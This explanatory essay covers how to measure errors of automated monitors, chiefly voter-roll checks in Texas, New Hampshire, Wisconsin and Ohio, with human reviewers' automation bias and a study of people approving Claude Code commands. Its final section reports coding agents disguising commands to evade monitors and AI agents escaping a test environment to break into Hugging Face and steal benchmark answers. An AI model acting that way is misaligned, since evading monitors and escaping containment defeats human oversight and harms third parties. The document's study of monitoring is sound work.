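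With a sample of 34, the share of recent local voters on the whole list could be from about 29 to 61 percent. Even 29 percent would be about 250 people, so 34 lookups were enough to show that the city should not remove everyone on the list. The state later blamed overstretched staff for a "miscommunication" and said no voter had lost their registration, according to NHPR's *State Says 'Miscommunication' to Blame for Notice Telling Towns to Remove Voters*.

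New Hampshire spent about a year checking whether its matches included people who had voted twice in November 2016. The Concord Monitor reports that the state started with 94,610 names, about one in nine of its voters, and ruled people out using middle names and the checklists that poll workers mark. Staff also searched public records and wrote to other states. By spring 2018 only 142 names remained, and the state had sent 51 of them to the attorney general, according to NHPR's *After Exhaustive Investigations, N.H. Officials Find No Widespread Fraud in Recent Elections*.

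The work took 817 staff hours, an average of only 31 seconds per match, so staff must have cleared most matches in bulk. The total works out to almost six hours for each of the 142 names that remained.

### How Texas counties checked SAVE's flags

Texas asked its counties to investigate the 2,724 voters flagged by SAVE, but its instructions were confusing. At a meeting, state staff told clerks to investigate each voter and then write to anyone whose citizenship they could not confirm. A follow-up email said the clerks should already have received more details from the state. Travis County's registration director replied that nobody had contacted him and that he had only just learned his county had 97 flagged voters. A state employee had told a Wharton County official that the state was holding back the lists because counties were busy with early voting, The Texas Tribune reports.

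A wrongly flagged citizen's chance of staying registered depended partly on which county they lived in. Some clerks waited for better guidance. Others did not know how to investigate citizenship and sent letters demanding proof. Some of the clerks who sent letters cancelled the registrations of voters who did not answer, while others left them in place. Chris McGinn, who leads the association of county election officials, told The Texas Tribune that many counties were uncomfortable "just blindly canceling voters" without knowing how the names got on the list.

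The best available evidence was in the state's driver's licence files, but several county officials had not thought to ask for it. Those who asked often got quick answers. In Randall County, for instance, one in five flagged voters had a US passport on record. At least 218 flagged voters in 11 counties had registered through the licensing department.

The state elections director, Christina Adkins, later gave two reasons for not checking these files first, according to Votebeat's *Texas is cross-referencing its list of potential noncitizen voters* (2026). The licensing department already used SAVE, so her office did not expect its records to differ much. The department's staff would also have had to look up each person by hand, leaving counties little time before the quiet period for the March primary began in early December.

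The first reason, a worry about relying on two sources with the same errors, was sensible but wrong, because the licence files also held citizenship documents that SAVE had missed. A small sample would have revealed this, as Ferruolo's did in Manchester.

Adkins was probably right about the time. When the state asked for the check, the department took from 4 May to 16 June 2026 to finish it, reviewing about 90 files per working day. A check that started in late October would have ended around the time the quiet period began. But waiting would have left at most 2,724 suspected noncitizens on a roll of 18 million for one more primary. Instead, counties cancelled the registrations of people who did not reply, and the state did not tell them to reinstate citizens with proof on file until late July. Some of those citizens may have been off the roll during the primary.

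Licence files have limits too. In Travis County, 26 of the 97 flagged voters had registered through the licensing department, which requires applicants to show proof of citizenship or lawful residence. Only eight of the 26 had proof of citizenship on file, as did three voters who had registered elsewhere, according to The Texas Tribune. The other 18 may still have been citizens, but a clerk could not have confirmed that from where they registered.

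Only Travis County had asked the state to run this check. Its registrar, Celia Israel, had pressed two state agencies for weeks before getting the results. In Cameron County, election administrator Remi Garza sent a second round of letters to voters who had not answered the first. A relative of one voter had told him that the voter was a citizen but was afraid to bring their papers to a county building because federal officers might be there.

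### The initials on the form

Brianna Lennon, the county clerk in Boone County, Missouri, had run its elections for seven years and had heard that SAVE might be inaccurate. When 74 of the county's voters were flagged, she pulled their registration forms. The second form carried the initials of one of her staff, who had helped the man register at his naturalisation ceremony.

Missouri had told clerks to suspend flagged voters while the state checked them. In January it sent Lennon a revised list of 33 names, which no longer included the man from the ceremony. By the state's account, then, at least 55 percent of the original flags were wrong. Lennon told The Texas Tribune that she would welcome data that correctly identified noncitizens, but would not remove anyone just because SAVE had flagged them.

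The initials were strong evidence because they came from a member of Lennon's staff who was at the event the federal data missed, not from SAVE or the Social Security records behind it. Luck also helped. A clerk with 74 forms might recognise a colleague's handwriting, but an office with thousands of flags needs a source it can search.

### What the successful reviews had in common

The reviewers who caught errors looked at information the software had not used. Ferruolo looked at voting histories, Lennon at paper forms, and Virginia's staff at Social Security digits. Ruth's clerk had no such information, so being more careful would not have helped. Ada County's staff had the digits but did not look at them.

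Review takes time, and election offices often have little of it. Gomen, Karusala and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech interviewed and surveyed 50 election officials in 20 states about the technology they use. Their paper, *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button*, traces many mistakes to poor design and reports that staff shortages lead to more of them. Texas sent out its list during early voting, one of the busiest times of the year for clerks.

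Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. Frank Phillips in Denton County, Texas, doubted his list but cancelled registrations anyway, as the state had instructed. Lennon and Ferruolo had similar doubts and declined to act. They knew no more than Phillips about most of the individual voters, and the main difference was that they felt freer to refuse.

The default when a reviewer does nothing matters just as much. New Hampshire instructed local officials to strike each name unless they had a reason for doubt, so an official who never looked for one would have removed every name. If a registration instead stays in place until someone records evidence that the flag is right, an overworked reviewer will create a backlog but won't remove voters without checking.

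These cases are weak evidence about how often review works. Reporters write about counties that made mistakes or resisted an order, but rarely about careful counties where nothing went wrong. Nobody gave the same flags to different offices and compared the results. A study of people who supervise AI agents came closer to that.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and edits software. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Anthropic published that figure in August, when it replaced the requests for most subscribers with a classifier that approves or blocks commands automatically. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the more convenient option was also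 safer.

A 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the two rates measure different things.

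The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission requests. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

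Testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

People blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue and habit are the likely causes, although testers who reached that point may also have been quicker to click from the start.

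Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5 percent, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, about 15 percent. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people too, which is a reason not to multiply the two miss rates as if they were independent.

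The setting probably affected the results, but it is hard to know in which direction. Testers may have been less careful than a developer working on a live database because they had no valuable files to lose, or more careful because they knew they were under evaluation. The comparison also counts only missed dangers, so a classifier that blocked every command would score 100 percent. Judging the classifier therefore requires its other error rates. Even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, though, they would still approve more than half of them.

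Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on. That advice is reasonable if the reviewer sees a few important changes and has time to understand them. Review would achieve much less if the reviewer had to click through hundreds of requests to reach those few.

### Approving and punishing

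Careless reviewers accept whatever the software proposes. When Claude Code proposes a harmful command, they let it run, and when a voter-roll monitor wrongly flags a registration as invalid, they remove an eligible voter from the rolls.

Incentives also favor approval, because it benefits the reviewer immediately, while a mistake may harm someone else much later. A developer who refuses a command delays their own work, and nearly every approval turns out fine. A clerk who rejects a flag may have to justify the decision to the state, whereas a wrongly removed voter may not complain until Election Day, if at all.

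Before a monitor goes live, its operator should work out what would happen to people if the reviewer approved every flag. If the result would be unacceptable, changing the question reviewers are asked may help more than urging them to concentrate. A form could ask the clerk which document shows that the voter is not a citizen, with no button that just confirms the flag. People are much more likely to read a request that appears only twice a day, so an AI agent's software could run routine, reversible commands without asking and request approval only for the few that could destroy something.

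### When people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), volunteers did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring the instruments. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments showed otherwise.

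Expertise only partly protects reviewers from a system's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82 and 46 percent correctly. All of them could see the mammogram itself, so having independent evidence in view did not guarantee that they would use it.

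Unlike in these experiments, nothing in the permission study recommended that the testers approve the dangerous command; the agent only asked to run it. Another plausible reason they approved it is that dangerous commands were rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for target objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. A tester who has just approved dozens of harmless commands is in a similar position.

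Human review can become less careful as a monitor becomes more accurate, because reviewers see fewer mistakes and have less reason to expect one. In Texas, at least 21 percent of flags were false, and at that rate a clerk will often come across a wrongly flagged citizen. If only 1 percent were false, the clerk might handle 100 flags before coming across one, and may have stopped looking for errors by then.

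Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people have to answer for. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that volunteers made fewer such errors if they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making them answer for other things, such as their response times, did not reduce these errors. Clerks who are judged by how quickly they clear the queue are therefore unlikely to catch many false flags.

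### Does a human reviewer excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that they legitimise flawed systems because people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. An agency can adopt a faulty tool because a human will have the final say, then blame that human when something goes wrong.

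SAVE's use in Texas fits this description closely. The federal agency that runs the tool let states decide what to do with the results, Texas left the investigating to its counties, and many counties just wrote to the voters. Each office could point to a later check, but if a citizen did not answer the letter, there may not have been one.

People do sometimes notice a machine's errors, even without warning. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show some of them incorrect risk scores. The screeners were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information, including what the caller had told them, and the authority to disagree.

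A legal requirement can also give a reviewer grounds to resist. Bates had more than his own opinion to support his objection to New Hampshire's instruction, because state law required a letter before most removals.

Neither reply fully answers Green, who does not propose letting the software decide alone. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports their planned form of oversight, and then to let the public review that case. This seems right, and the Allegheny study is the sort of evidence that would count. A promise that a human will review every flag should not count in favor of adopting a monitor until someone has measured what the reviews catch.

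### How many reviewers a monitor needs

Some review steps are sure to fail because there are not enough people to do them. The basic calculation is simple:

reviewers needed = flags per day × minutes per flag / working minutes per reviewer per day

Suppose a monitor produces 600 flags a day and each takes 12 minutes to check independently. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases can check 30, so the operator needs 20 reviewers but has hired four.

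| Plan | Flags a person checks per day | Minutes per flag | Reviewers needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check every flag properly | 600 | 12 | 20 |
| Hurry through every flag | 600 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Clear 60 percent by automatic lookup first | 240 | 12 | 8 |
| Check a fifth and leave the rest pending | 120 | 12 | 4 |

Operators tend to end up with the second plan because it needs no decision. Reviewers work faster as the queue grows, and they drop the slow search for outside evidence first. New Hampshire averaged 31 seconds per match only because staff could rule out most names in bulk, as in the third plan. That approach works if the lookup uses a source the monitor has not already used, and if someone checks a sample of the cases it clears.

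The fourth plan is safe when a pending flag has no effect on the person, but dangerous if the monitor suspends people while their flags are pending. If the operator lacks the resources for any of the plans, it can raise the monitor's threshold to flag fewer cases, though the monitor will then miss more of the cases it should catch.

Even 20 reviewers would be too few in practice, because flags come in bursts, people take holidays, and a team with no spare capacity never catches up after a busy week. A team of 24, a fifth more, would be safer.

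The same arithmetic largely explains why many Claude Code users bypass permission requests. Anthropic says these requests can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At one minute each, 200 requests would take three hours and 20 minutes. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or turned off the requests for shell commands.

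### Testing the reviewers

Operators commonly track how often reviewers overrule the monitor. This rate is easy to collect and can show that reviewers are approving flags without really checking them, provided the operator has a separate estimate of how many flags are false. Suppose an audit shows that 21 percent of flags are false and reviewers overrule 2 percent. Even if every overruling is correct, reviewers are catching less than a tenth of the false flags.

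A high overrule rate is harder to interpret. It may mean that the monitor is poor and the reviewers are good, or that reviewers have grown tired of flags and dismiss them without looking. To tell these apart, the operator can mix in cases whose answers it already knows. Imagine three reviewers of citizenship flags who each unknowingly receive 50 confirmed citizens and 50 confirmed noncitizens:

| Reviewer | Citizens cleared | Noncitizens cleared | Likelihood ratio of a clearance |
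|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Looks for outside evidence | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 15 |
| Approves nearly every flag | 2 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 1 |
| Guesses | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1 |

The third reviewer overrules half of all flags and is no more useful than the second. The first reviewer makes a real difference. If 79 percent of flags were correct before this person's review, about 97 percent of those that remained would be correct.

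The experiment with 1,053 testers was also a seeded test, with one known case per person. The main danger in such a test is that a mistake could have real consequences, and the experiment avoided this by changing only the text on the screen. An election office that adds known cases to its review queue needs a similar safeguard, so that a reviewer's mistake cannot cancel a real registration.

Seeded cases should be rare and look ordinary. If half of the flags in a test are false, reviewers will be more alert than they are in normal work, and the results will overstate their usual accuracy. But when seeded cases are rare, it takes a long time to collect enough of them. A reviewer who gets 20 in a row right could still be missing about 15 percent, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to a pilot of a citizenship check. Pooling results across a team provides enough cases sooner, though it can hide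 one reviewer who approves everything.

An operator can measure how much reviewers defer to a monitor by hiding its conclusion from some of them. For example, one clerk could get a voter's file with a note that SAVE has flagged the person as a noncitizen, while another gets the same file without the note. Each clerk then decides whether the records show citizenship. If clerks who see the flag conclude much more often that the voter is a noncitizen, the flag is influencing them beyond the other evidence in the file. Some of that influence may be justified, since a flag is itself evidence, so the operator should also compare how often each group is right.

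It also helps to record how far into a shift reviewers make each decision and what outside evidence they use. If their performance falls after 50 cases, shorter shifts may fix it. If they usually leave the space for outside evidence blank, they are probably just repeating the software's comparison.

If a review step fails these tests and the operator cannot fix it, the operator should choose its actions as though nobody had reviewed the flags. In Texas, that would have meant assuming that a citizen's registration depended on a tool that was right at most 79 percent of the time.

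## Measure the errors and who bears them

Texas can give only an upper limit for SAVE's precision because it has not resolved most of the flagged voters' cases. Few operators of other monitors have better figures on their errors. An operator usually learns that a flag was wrong when the flagged person provides proof, and acting on the flag can make the person less likely to do so. If a county cancels a citizen's registration and the citizen stays home on Election Day, the records look the same as if the flag had been right.

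Ohio removed about 270,000 registrations in early 2019. Its secretary of state, Frank LaRose, then spent $130,000 mailing registration forms to the people removed, and 540 came back. According to Statehouse News Bureau's *Secretary Of State Plans Another Outreach To Deleted Voters* (2019), LaRose concluded that what remains on such a list is "mostly bad data, outdated information". The 0.2 percent return rate doesn't establish this, though it may be true, because many recipients may still have lived at the address and thrown the form away.

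### How unanswered notices inflate precision

In Denton County, Texas, 12 of SAVE's 84 flags proved wrong and 14 appeared right, and the county cancelled the other 58 registrations without finding out. SAVE's precision there depends almost entirely on what we assume about those 58 people:

| Assumption about the 58 | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| All are noncitizens | 72 of 84 | 86% |
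| Same mix as the settled cases | about 45 of 84 | 54% |
| All are citizens | 14 of 84 | 17% |

An official who counts every cancelled registration as a confirmed noncitizen would report 86 percent. The middle row assumes that people who answer official letters resemble people who don't. Without more evidence, the official can say only that the figure is between 17 and 86 percent.

The best way to narrow such a range is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of the people who haven't replied, using phone calls, visits and other agencies' files. Suppose a larger county has flagged 1,000 people and confirmed that 40 are noncitizens and 60 are citizens, while the other 900 haven't answered their letters. Precision could be anywhere from 4 to 94 percent. Staff pick 100 of the 900 at random and settle 90 cases, finding 63 noncitizens and 27 citizens. Since the remaining ten could be either,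 the range for all 1,000 flags shrinks to between 61 and 70 percent. Allowing for sampling error widens it to roughly 52 to 78 percent, still far narrower than the original range.

### Wisconsin's movers poll books

The best measurement of a voter-roll monitor's errors came from Wisconsin, which partly reversed its decision to remove flagged voters. In October 2017 ERIC, a data-sharing consortium, told the state that 341,855 of its registered voters might have moved. Wisconsin mailed each one a postcard, and 6,153 people confirmed that they were still eligible at their address. The state then took the other 335,702 off the rolls. It could do so immediately because it is exempt from the federal law that makes most states wait through two elections.

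Some of these people turned up to vote in the February 2018 primary. In response, the state elections commission restored 12,133 registrations that seemed to have been deactivated by mistake. For the April, August and November elections, it listed most of the remaining suspected movers in separate poll books. Anyone listed there could vote by signing the book to certify that they still lived at the address. Since the flag no longer kept people from voting, their votes could be used to find people who had been flagged by mistake.

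*The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) used Wisconsin's public poll books because ERIC bars disclosure of its data. The researchers had asked almost every ERIC state for its flags, and "every state told us no", Marc Meredith told Penn Today. They requested poll books from Wisconsin's 20 largest municipalities and a random sample of smaller ones, which gave them 60,145 suspected movers. They looked up each person in the statewide voter file before and after the 2018 elections, then weighted the results to represent the whole state.

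They estimated that 9,015 of the 259,650 people in the books statewide (3.5 percent) had voted at the address ERIC had flagged as out of date. About 730 more had voted at the flagged address under a new registration number, which raises the share to about 4 percent.

That 4 percent is a lower bound because someone who had not moved but did not vote looks the same in these records as someone who had moved away. Only about 41 percent of all Wisconsin registrants voted in those three elections under their existing registration numbers. The books also left out the 12,133 people whose registrations the state had already restored.

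Among suspected movers who voted somewhere in Wisconsin in 2018, about 9 percent voted at the flagged address. Huber and colleagues think this is probably an upper bound, since a vote at an old address is easier to trace than a vote at a new one. The estimate also assumes that ERIC was equally accurate for voters and non-voters, which nobody has checked.

The 4 percent figure covers only people who had not answered the postcard. To judge ERIC's original flags, we should add the 6,153 people who confirmed their address and the 12,133 whom the state restored. That makes about 28,000 known or likely errors among 341,855 flags, so at least 8 percent were wrong.

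Only 6,153 of those 28,000 people, or 22 percent, sent the postcard back. The true share is probably lower, because anyone else who had stayed put did not reply either. Huber and colleagues recommend more attempts at contact. They also suggest treating the 83,743 people whose cards came back undeliverable differently from the 251,959 who did not respond, because undeliverable mail is better evidence of a move than a lack of response.

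The researchers say that most of the people ERIC flagged had moved, and they do not argue against using it. They object to states treating its flags as proof of a move rather than as evidence.

### Who was wrongly flagged in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's voter file does not record race, so Huber and colleagues estimated it from each person's surname and neighbourhood. They found that about 2.7 percent of white suspected movers had voted at the flagged address, compared with about 6.5 percent of minority suspected movers.

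Higher turnout among minority voters does not explain this gap. Among suspected movers who voted under their original registration, about 10 percent of white voters did so at the flagged address, compared with more than 21 percent of Black voters and 17 percent of Hispanic voters. Comparing people within the same municipality shrank the overall gap by about a third.

Accounting for apartments and shared households left the racial gap almost unchanged. The researchers had expected apartments to explain much of the gap, because two agencies can easily write a unit number differently. But people in multi-unit buildings were slightly less likely to have voted at the flagged address, possibly because the elections commission had already looked for mismatched unit numbers.

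The researchers now suspect that frequent moves are the cause. If someone registers at one address, moves away and later moves back, an agency may have trouble telling which address is current. Minority residents move more often on average. The researchers had no data on past moves, so they could not test this explanation.

These percentages are shares of flags that were wrong, not false-positive rates. For example, a check might detect 80 percent of movers and wrongly flag 1 percent of everyone else in each of two groups of 10,000 voters. If 10 percent of the first group have moved, 90 of its 890 flags are wrong, or 10 percent. If 15 percent of the second group have moved, 85 of its 1,285 flags are wrong, or 7 percent.

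If a check has equal error rates across groups, a smaller share of its flags should therefore be wrong in groups that move more. Wisconsin had the opposite pattern. Unless ERIC is much worse at detecting real moves by minority voters, the gap in false-positive rates is probably wider than the one the study reported.

### Other sources of unequal error

A rule that flags people because they match another record, as Crosscheck's did, most often wrongly flags people with common names. Communities where many families share a few surnames will therefore have more false matches.

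A rule that flags people for *failing* to match harms different people. Georgia's "exact match" law put a registration on hold if its details did not agree exactly with licensing or Social Security records. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, a review of research on record linkage, notes that a typing error or a different spelling of a name could be enough, and cites evidence that the law could mainly affect non-white voters. Strict matching caused the problem in Georgia, although a stricter rule would have protected people from Crosscheck.

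Old records also cause uneven errors, as SAVE's outdated entries for naturalised citizens did. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (Chaudhary, 2026) uses North Carolina's voter rolls to test how long a record of who lives together stays correct. After eight years, a file built from the 2016 roll still contained the addresses of 83 percent of the people who remained registered. But its list of the other voters in the household was exactly right for only 32 percent of the people it found, and for about one in five of those who had moved. An operator who checks only whether lookups succeed would think the file was still accurate.

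Sometimes the software an office uses causes the errors. In Ohio in 2019, one vendor's system wrongly marked 1,641 recent voters as inactive, according to a newspaper analysis in Governing's *Hundreds of Voters Purged From Rolls After Ohio Vendors Mistake*. Four counties accounted for 1,483 of them. A random check of 300 names from the statewide list would have included only about two of these errors on average, so an operator should also sample each data source separately.

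### Unequal harm after a flag

A group with a lower false-positive rate can still suffer more lasting harm if its members are less likely to correct errors in time. Suppose a check wrongly flags 20 in every 10,000 people in one group, and 10 percent of them fail to correct the error in time. That leaves two people in every 10,000 with lasting harm. In another group, the check wrongly flags only 10 in every 10,000, but 60 percent of them fail to correct the error in time, which leaves six.

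The Bipartisan Policy Center points out that federal law gives suspected movers years to correct a mistake but has no specific rules on protections for suspected noncitizens. The center recommends matching the protections to the quality of the evidence.

Voters also differ in how easily they can use a remedy. Through 2022, Ohio temporarily let some people whose registrations it had cancelled cast provisional ballots. But in USA Today's *Ohio’s voter registration purge targeted thousands in error*, Jen Miller of the League of Women Voters of Ohio said that some voters feared those ballots wouldn't count, "so they just leave".

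An operator needs to measure unequal false-positive rates and unequal harm separately because they have different solutions. Better data or a better matching rule can reduce the differences in false-positive rates. Unequal harm can persist even if the false-positive rate is equally low in every group, and reducing it requires clearer notices, more time to respond or an easier appeal.

### Errors in the records used for checking

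Operators often judge flags against another set of records, which can be wrong too. Goel and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated double votes from electronic records of who had voted. They audited some of those records in Philadelphia, where staff scan a bar code next to each voter's name after an election. In 47 randomly chosen precincts, auditors compared the electronic file for the 2010 election with the poll books that voters had signed. The electronic file showed a vote for 1 percent of the registrations that had none in the poll book.

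That small error rate makes a large difference because real double votes are so rare. In the 2012 sample, about 1.6 million voters had a second registration in another state. If clerks wrongly marked 1 percent of those second registrations as used, they would have created about 16,000 apparent double votes, compared with the original estimate of 21,724 for the sample. Correcting for errors at Philadelphia's rate would cut the national estimate from 33,346 to about 10,000, or one double vote for every 13,000 votes.

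One city's error rate may not apply elsewhere. Philadelphia has an experienced professional staff, and scanning its bar codes should be more reliable than typing names by hand, but Pennsylvania's voter files are known for having more discrepancies than most. The audit also could not detect mistakes in the poll books, such as a voter signing on the wrong line.

The Wisconsin study depends on the same kind of record. If clerks there wrongly recorded votes for 1 percent of the suspected movers who did not vote, those mistakes would account for about 1,800 of the apparent errors, and the lower bound would fall from about 4 percent to about 3 percent. No one has measured how often Wisconsin clerks make this mistake, so the 4 percent minimum is slightly less secure than it seems.

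### Ohio asks outsiders to check

In the summer of 2019, Ohio gave voting rights groups a spreadsheet of 235,000 registrations that it planned to cancel in September. Miller looked through it, then checked her own status online and found that she was set to be removed too. She had voted three times the year before, according to The New York Times' *Ohio Was Set to Purge 235,000 Voters*.

Steve Tingley-Hock, a database consultant who downloads Ohio's voter files as a hobby, compared the list with his own database and found thousands of active voters on it. About 20,000 of the wrongly listed names were in Franklin County, which includes Columbus. Reporters at The Columbus Dispatch found the 1,641 vendor errors, and Franklin County officials found about 1,100 people who had signed petitions, which counts as voter activity in Ohio.

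The official count of 40,672 registrations that stayed active appears to mix errors with replies from voters. The Associated Press (2019) reported that these registrations stayed active because voters "took the required actions or qualified for exemptions". By mid-September, about 14,000 people had updated their addresses or responded to outreach. Some of them had presumably moved, so the state was right to question their old addresses. The New York Times, however, reported that around 40,000 people, nearly one in five, should not have been on the list, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Messy Politics of Voter Purges* (2019) attributed more than 40,000 names to mistakes by counties or software.

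The separate errors that news outlets described total about 22,700, or 10 percent of the list, though some may overlap. Outsiders found nearly all of them. The full 40,672 would be 17 percent. It seems reasonable to conclude that at least about a tenth of the list was wrong, and that 20 percent overstates the documented mistakes.

Even an error-free list under Ohio's rules would have included eligible voters. Jim Buxton had lived in central Ohio since 1996 and apparently never voted. Franklin County correctly identified him as inactive and cancelled his registration in January 2019, though he was still eligible to vote. That November he wanted to vote on a local school issue, and a legal settlement allowed him to cast a provisional ballot.

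No one published the January list in advance. After errors were found in the second list, LaRose's office did not check the January one, so reporters did. They found that officials had removed at least 17 active voters in five counties, and Franklin County had already reinstated another 123. Shelby County had told the state that it removed 845 voters, but after changing software vendors it could produce only 210 names. LaRose said of the public list that "transparency works", and the contrast with the January list supports his claim.

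Ohio published another list in June 2024, with 158,857 names. Sweeney and Visnaw found that between 1,761 and 2,395 of the people listed, or 1 to 1.5 percent, were registered under the same name and address just before the November election. The rate was 6.3 percent in Trumbull County (92 of 1,461 people).

They suggest that Ohio's process may be more accurate than Wisconsin's, which had a 4 percent error rate. The comparison is weak because the states offered different ways to correct a mistake. Suspected movers in Wisconsin could sign at the polls, while Ohioans had to discover the problem and fix it before the registration deadline. If an operator counts only the mistakes that people correct, making appeals harder will lower its apparent error rate.

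Publishing names is a suitable way to check a list of inactive voters, since voter rolls are already public in many states. It would be a bad way to check a list of suspected criminals or noncitizens, because the publicity would harm anyone wrongly named. The operator of such a list can instead let people look up their own status privately and give the full list to independent auditors under a confidentiality agreement.

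### A measurement plan

An operator should decide before launch what would make a flag wrong. "The voter has not moved" and "the voter has been active in the past six years" are different standards, and Buxton's case shows that they can give opposite answers. The operator should then investigate a random sample of flags every week before acting on them, using sources the monitor did not use. Where waiting would do little harm, the operator can also delay action on a random group of flagged people and observe what happens, as Wisconsin did without planning to.

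Comparing groups takes larger samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap like Wisconsin's, 2.7 percent against 6.5 percent, an operator needs to check about 470 flags from each group. If one group makes up a tenth of the flags, a simple random sample would need about 4,700 cases to include 470 from that group, whereas sampling the two groups separately would take about 940.

The operator also needs to check unflagged cases to estimate the detection rate. Suppose a monitor has correctly flagged 300 cases and left 100,000 unflagged, including 2,000 that scored just below the threshold. Staff check 200 of these near misses and find ten real problems, which suggests about 100 among all 2,000. They also check 300 of the other 98,000 and find none. By the 3/*n* rule, this rules out only rates above 1 percent, so those 98,000 could still include up to 980 real problems. The detection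 rate is then between about 22 and 75 percent, and narrowing that range requires a larger sample.

For each flag, the log should contain:

- the exact claim, the data source and its date, and the version of the rule that produced the flag
- the action taken, and anyone else who received the flag
- whether the notice arrived, came back or went unanswered
- what any later investigation found, and how long a correction took

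The operator should keep this log separately from the working system, so that a change of vendor does not erase it as it did in Shelby County. When it publishes results, it should report unresolved cases as their own category and give precision two ways, first assuming that all of those cases were flagged correctly and then assuming that none were. It should also break the figures down by data source and by group, unless the numbers are so small that they would identify someone.

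The operator also needs to decide in advance when to stop acting on flags, because it will be tempted to explain away bad results. Suppose the planned action is justified only if at least 90 percent of flags are correct, and staff check 50 random flags a week. The operator might stop if ten or more of the 50 are wrong in any week. A monitor whose flags are right 90 percent of the time would fail this test by chance about once in 40 weeks. If the accuracy of its flags had dropped to 70 percent, it would fail about 96 percent of the time. Cases that staff can't settle should count as wrong, which gives the operator a reason to investigate them properly.

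If a fault in one data source could have affected many people, the operator should suspend every action based on that source immediately, without waiting for the weekly count. It should also reopen past flags that relied on the source. The actions should resume only after the operator has found the cause and a new random sample has passed the test.

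## Apply the method to monitors of AI agents

A company that runs AI agents could adopt most of that measurement plan unchanged, but some of the rules that protect voters make little sense for software.

### How far the comparison holds

Voter-roll checks and monitors of AI agents both screen huge numbers of cases for a rare problem. SAVE found at most 2,146 noncitizens among 18 million voters in Texas, and most of what a coding agent does is similarly harmless, such as opening files, running tests and fixing typos. Both also rely on proxies. Crosscheck's promoters treated a shared name and birth date as a sign of double voting. An engineer might treat a delete command as a sign that an agent has exceeded its instructions, though users often want things deleted.

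The people who receive the flags face similar pressure to act. A secretary of state who has announced 2,724 potential noncitizens can't easily leave them all on the roll. A security team will have to explain itself if it ignores a flag just before an incident, but usually not if it stops a harmless agent.

The comparison with voter rolls starts to fail when the agent can respond to the monitor, because voters don't change their names to escape a matching rule. An agent may try another route after a block, and training may teach it to avoid flags if the developer rewards agents that get past the monitor. OpenAI has caught some of its own coding agents disguising commands. A detection rate measured on agents that hide nothing probably overstates how often the monitor will catch agents that hide what they do.

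A missed case can also do far more damage than an outdated registration. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

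A monitor with even a 1 in 1,000 chance of flagging each of those actions, independently of the others, would have raised about 18 flags, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the delay. More likely, no monitor covered those agents, the actions all fell into the same blind spot, or nobody followed up on the flags.

False positives usually do less harm in agent monitoring than in voter-roll matching, because an agent can often retry a blocked command or restart from a saved copy of its work, while a citizen who misses an election can't get that vote back. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable, and the people waiting for the agent's work lose time whenever it stops.

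It is also harder to say when a flag on an agent is wrong. Whether Ruth Alvarez moved has a definite answer, but whether an action is anomalous depends on what the operator compares it with, and whether the user permitted it may depend on something the user never said. The question of permission matters a great deal in tests of coding agents.

### Intrusion detection had the problem first

Computer security researchers worked through the base-rate arithmetic long before companies used AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million events and suffers two attacks a day. Each attack leaves traces in about ten events, so about 20 of the million events belong to an attack.

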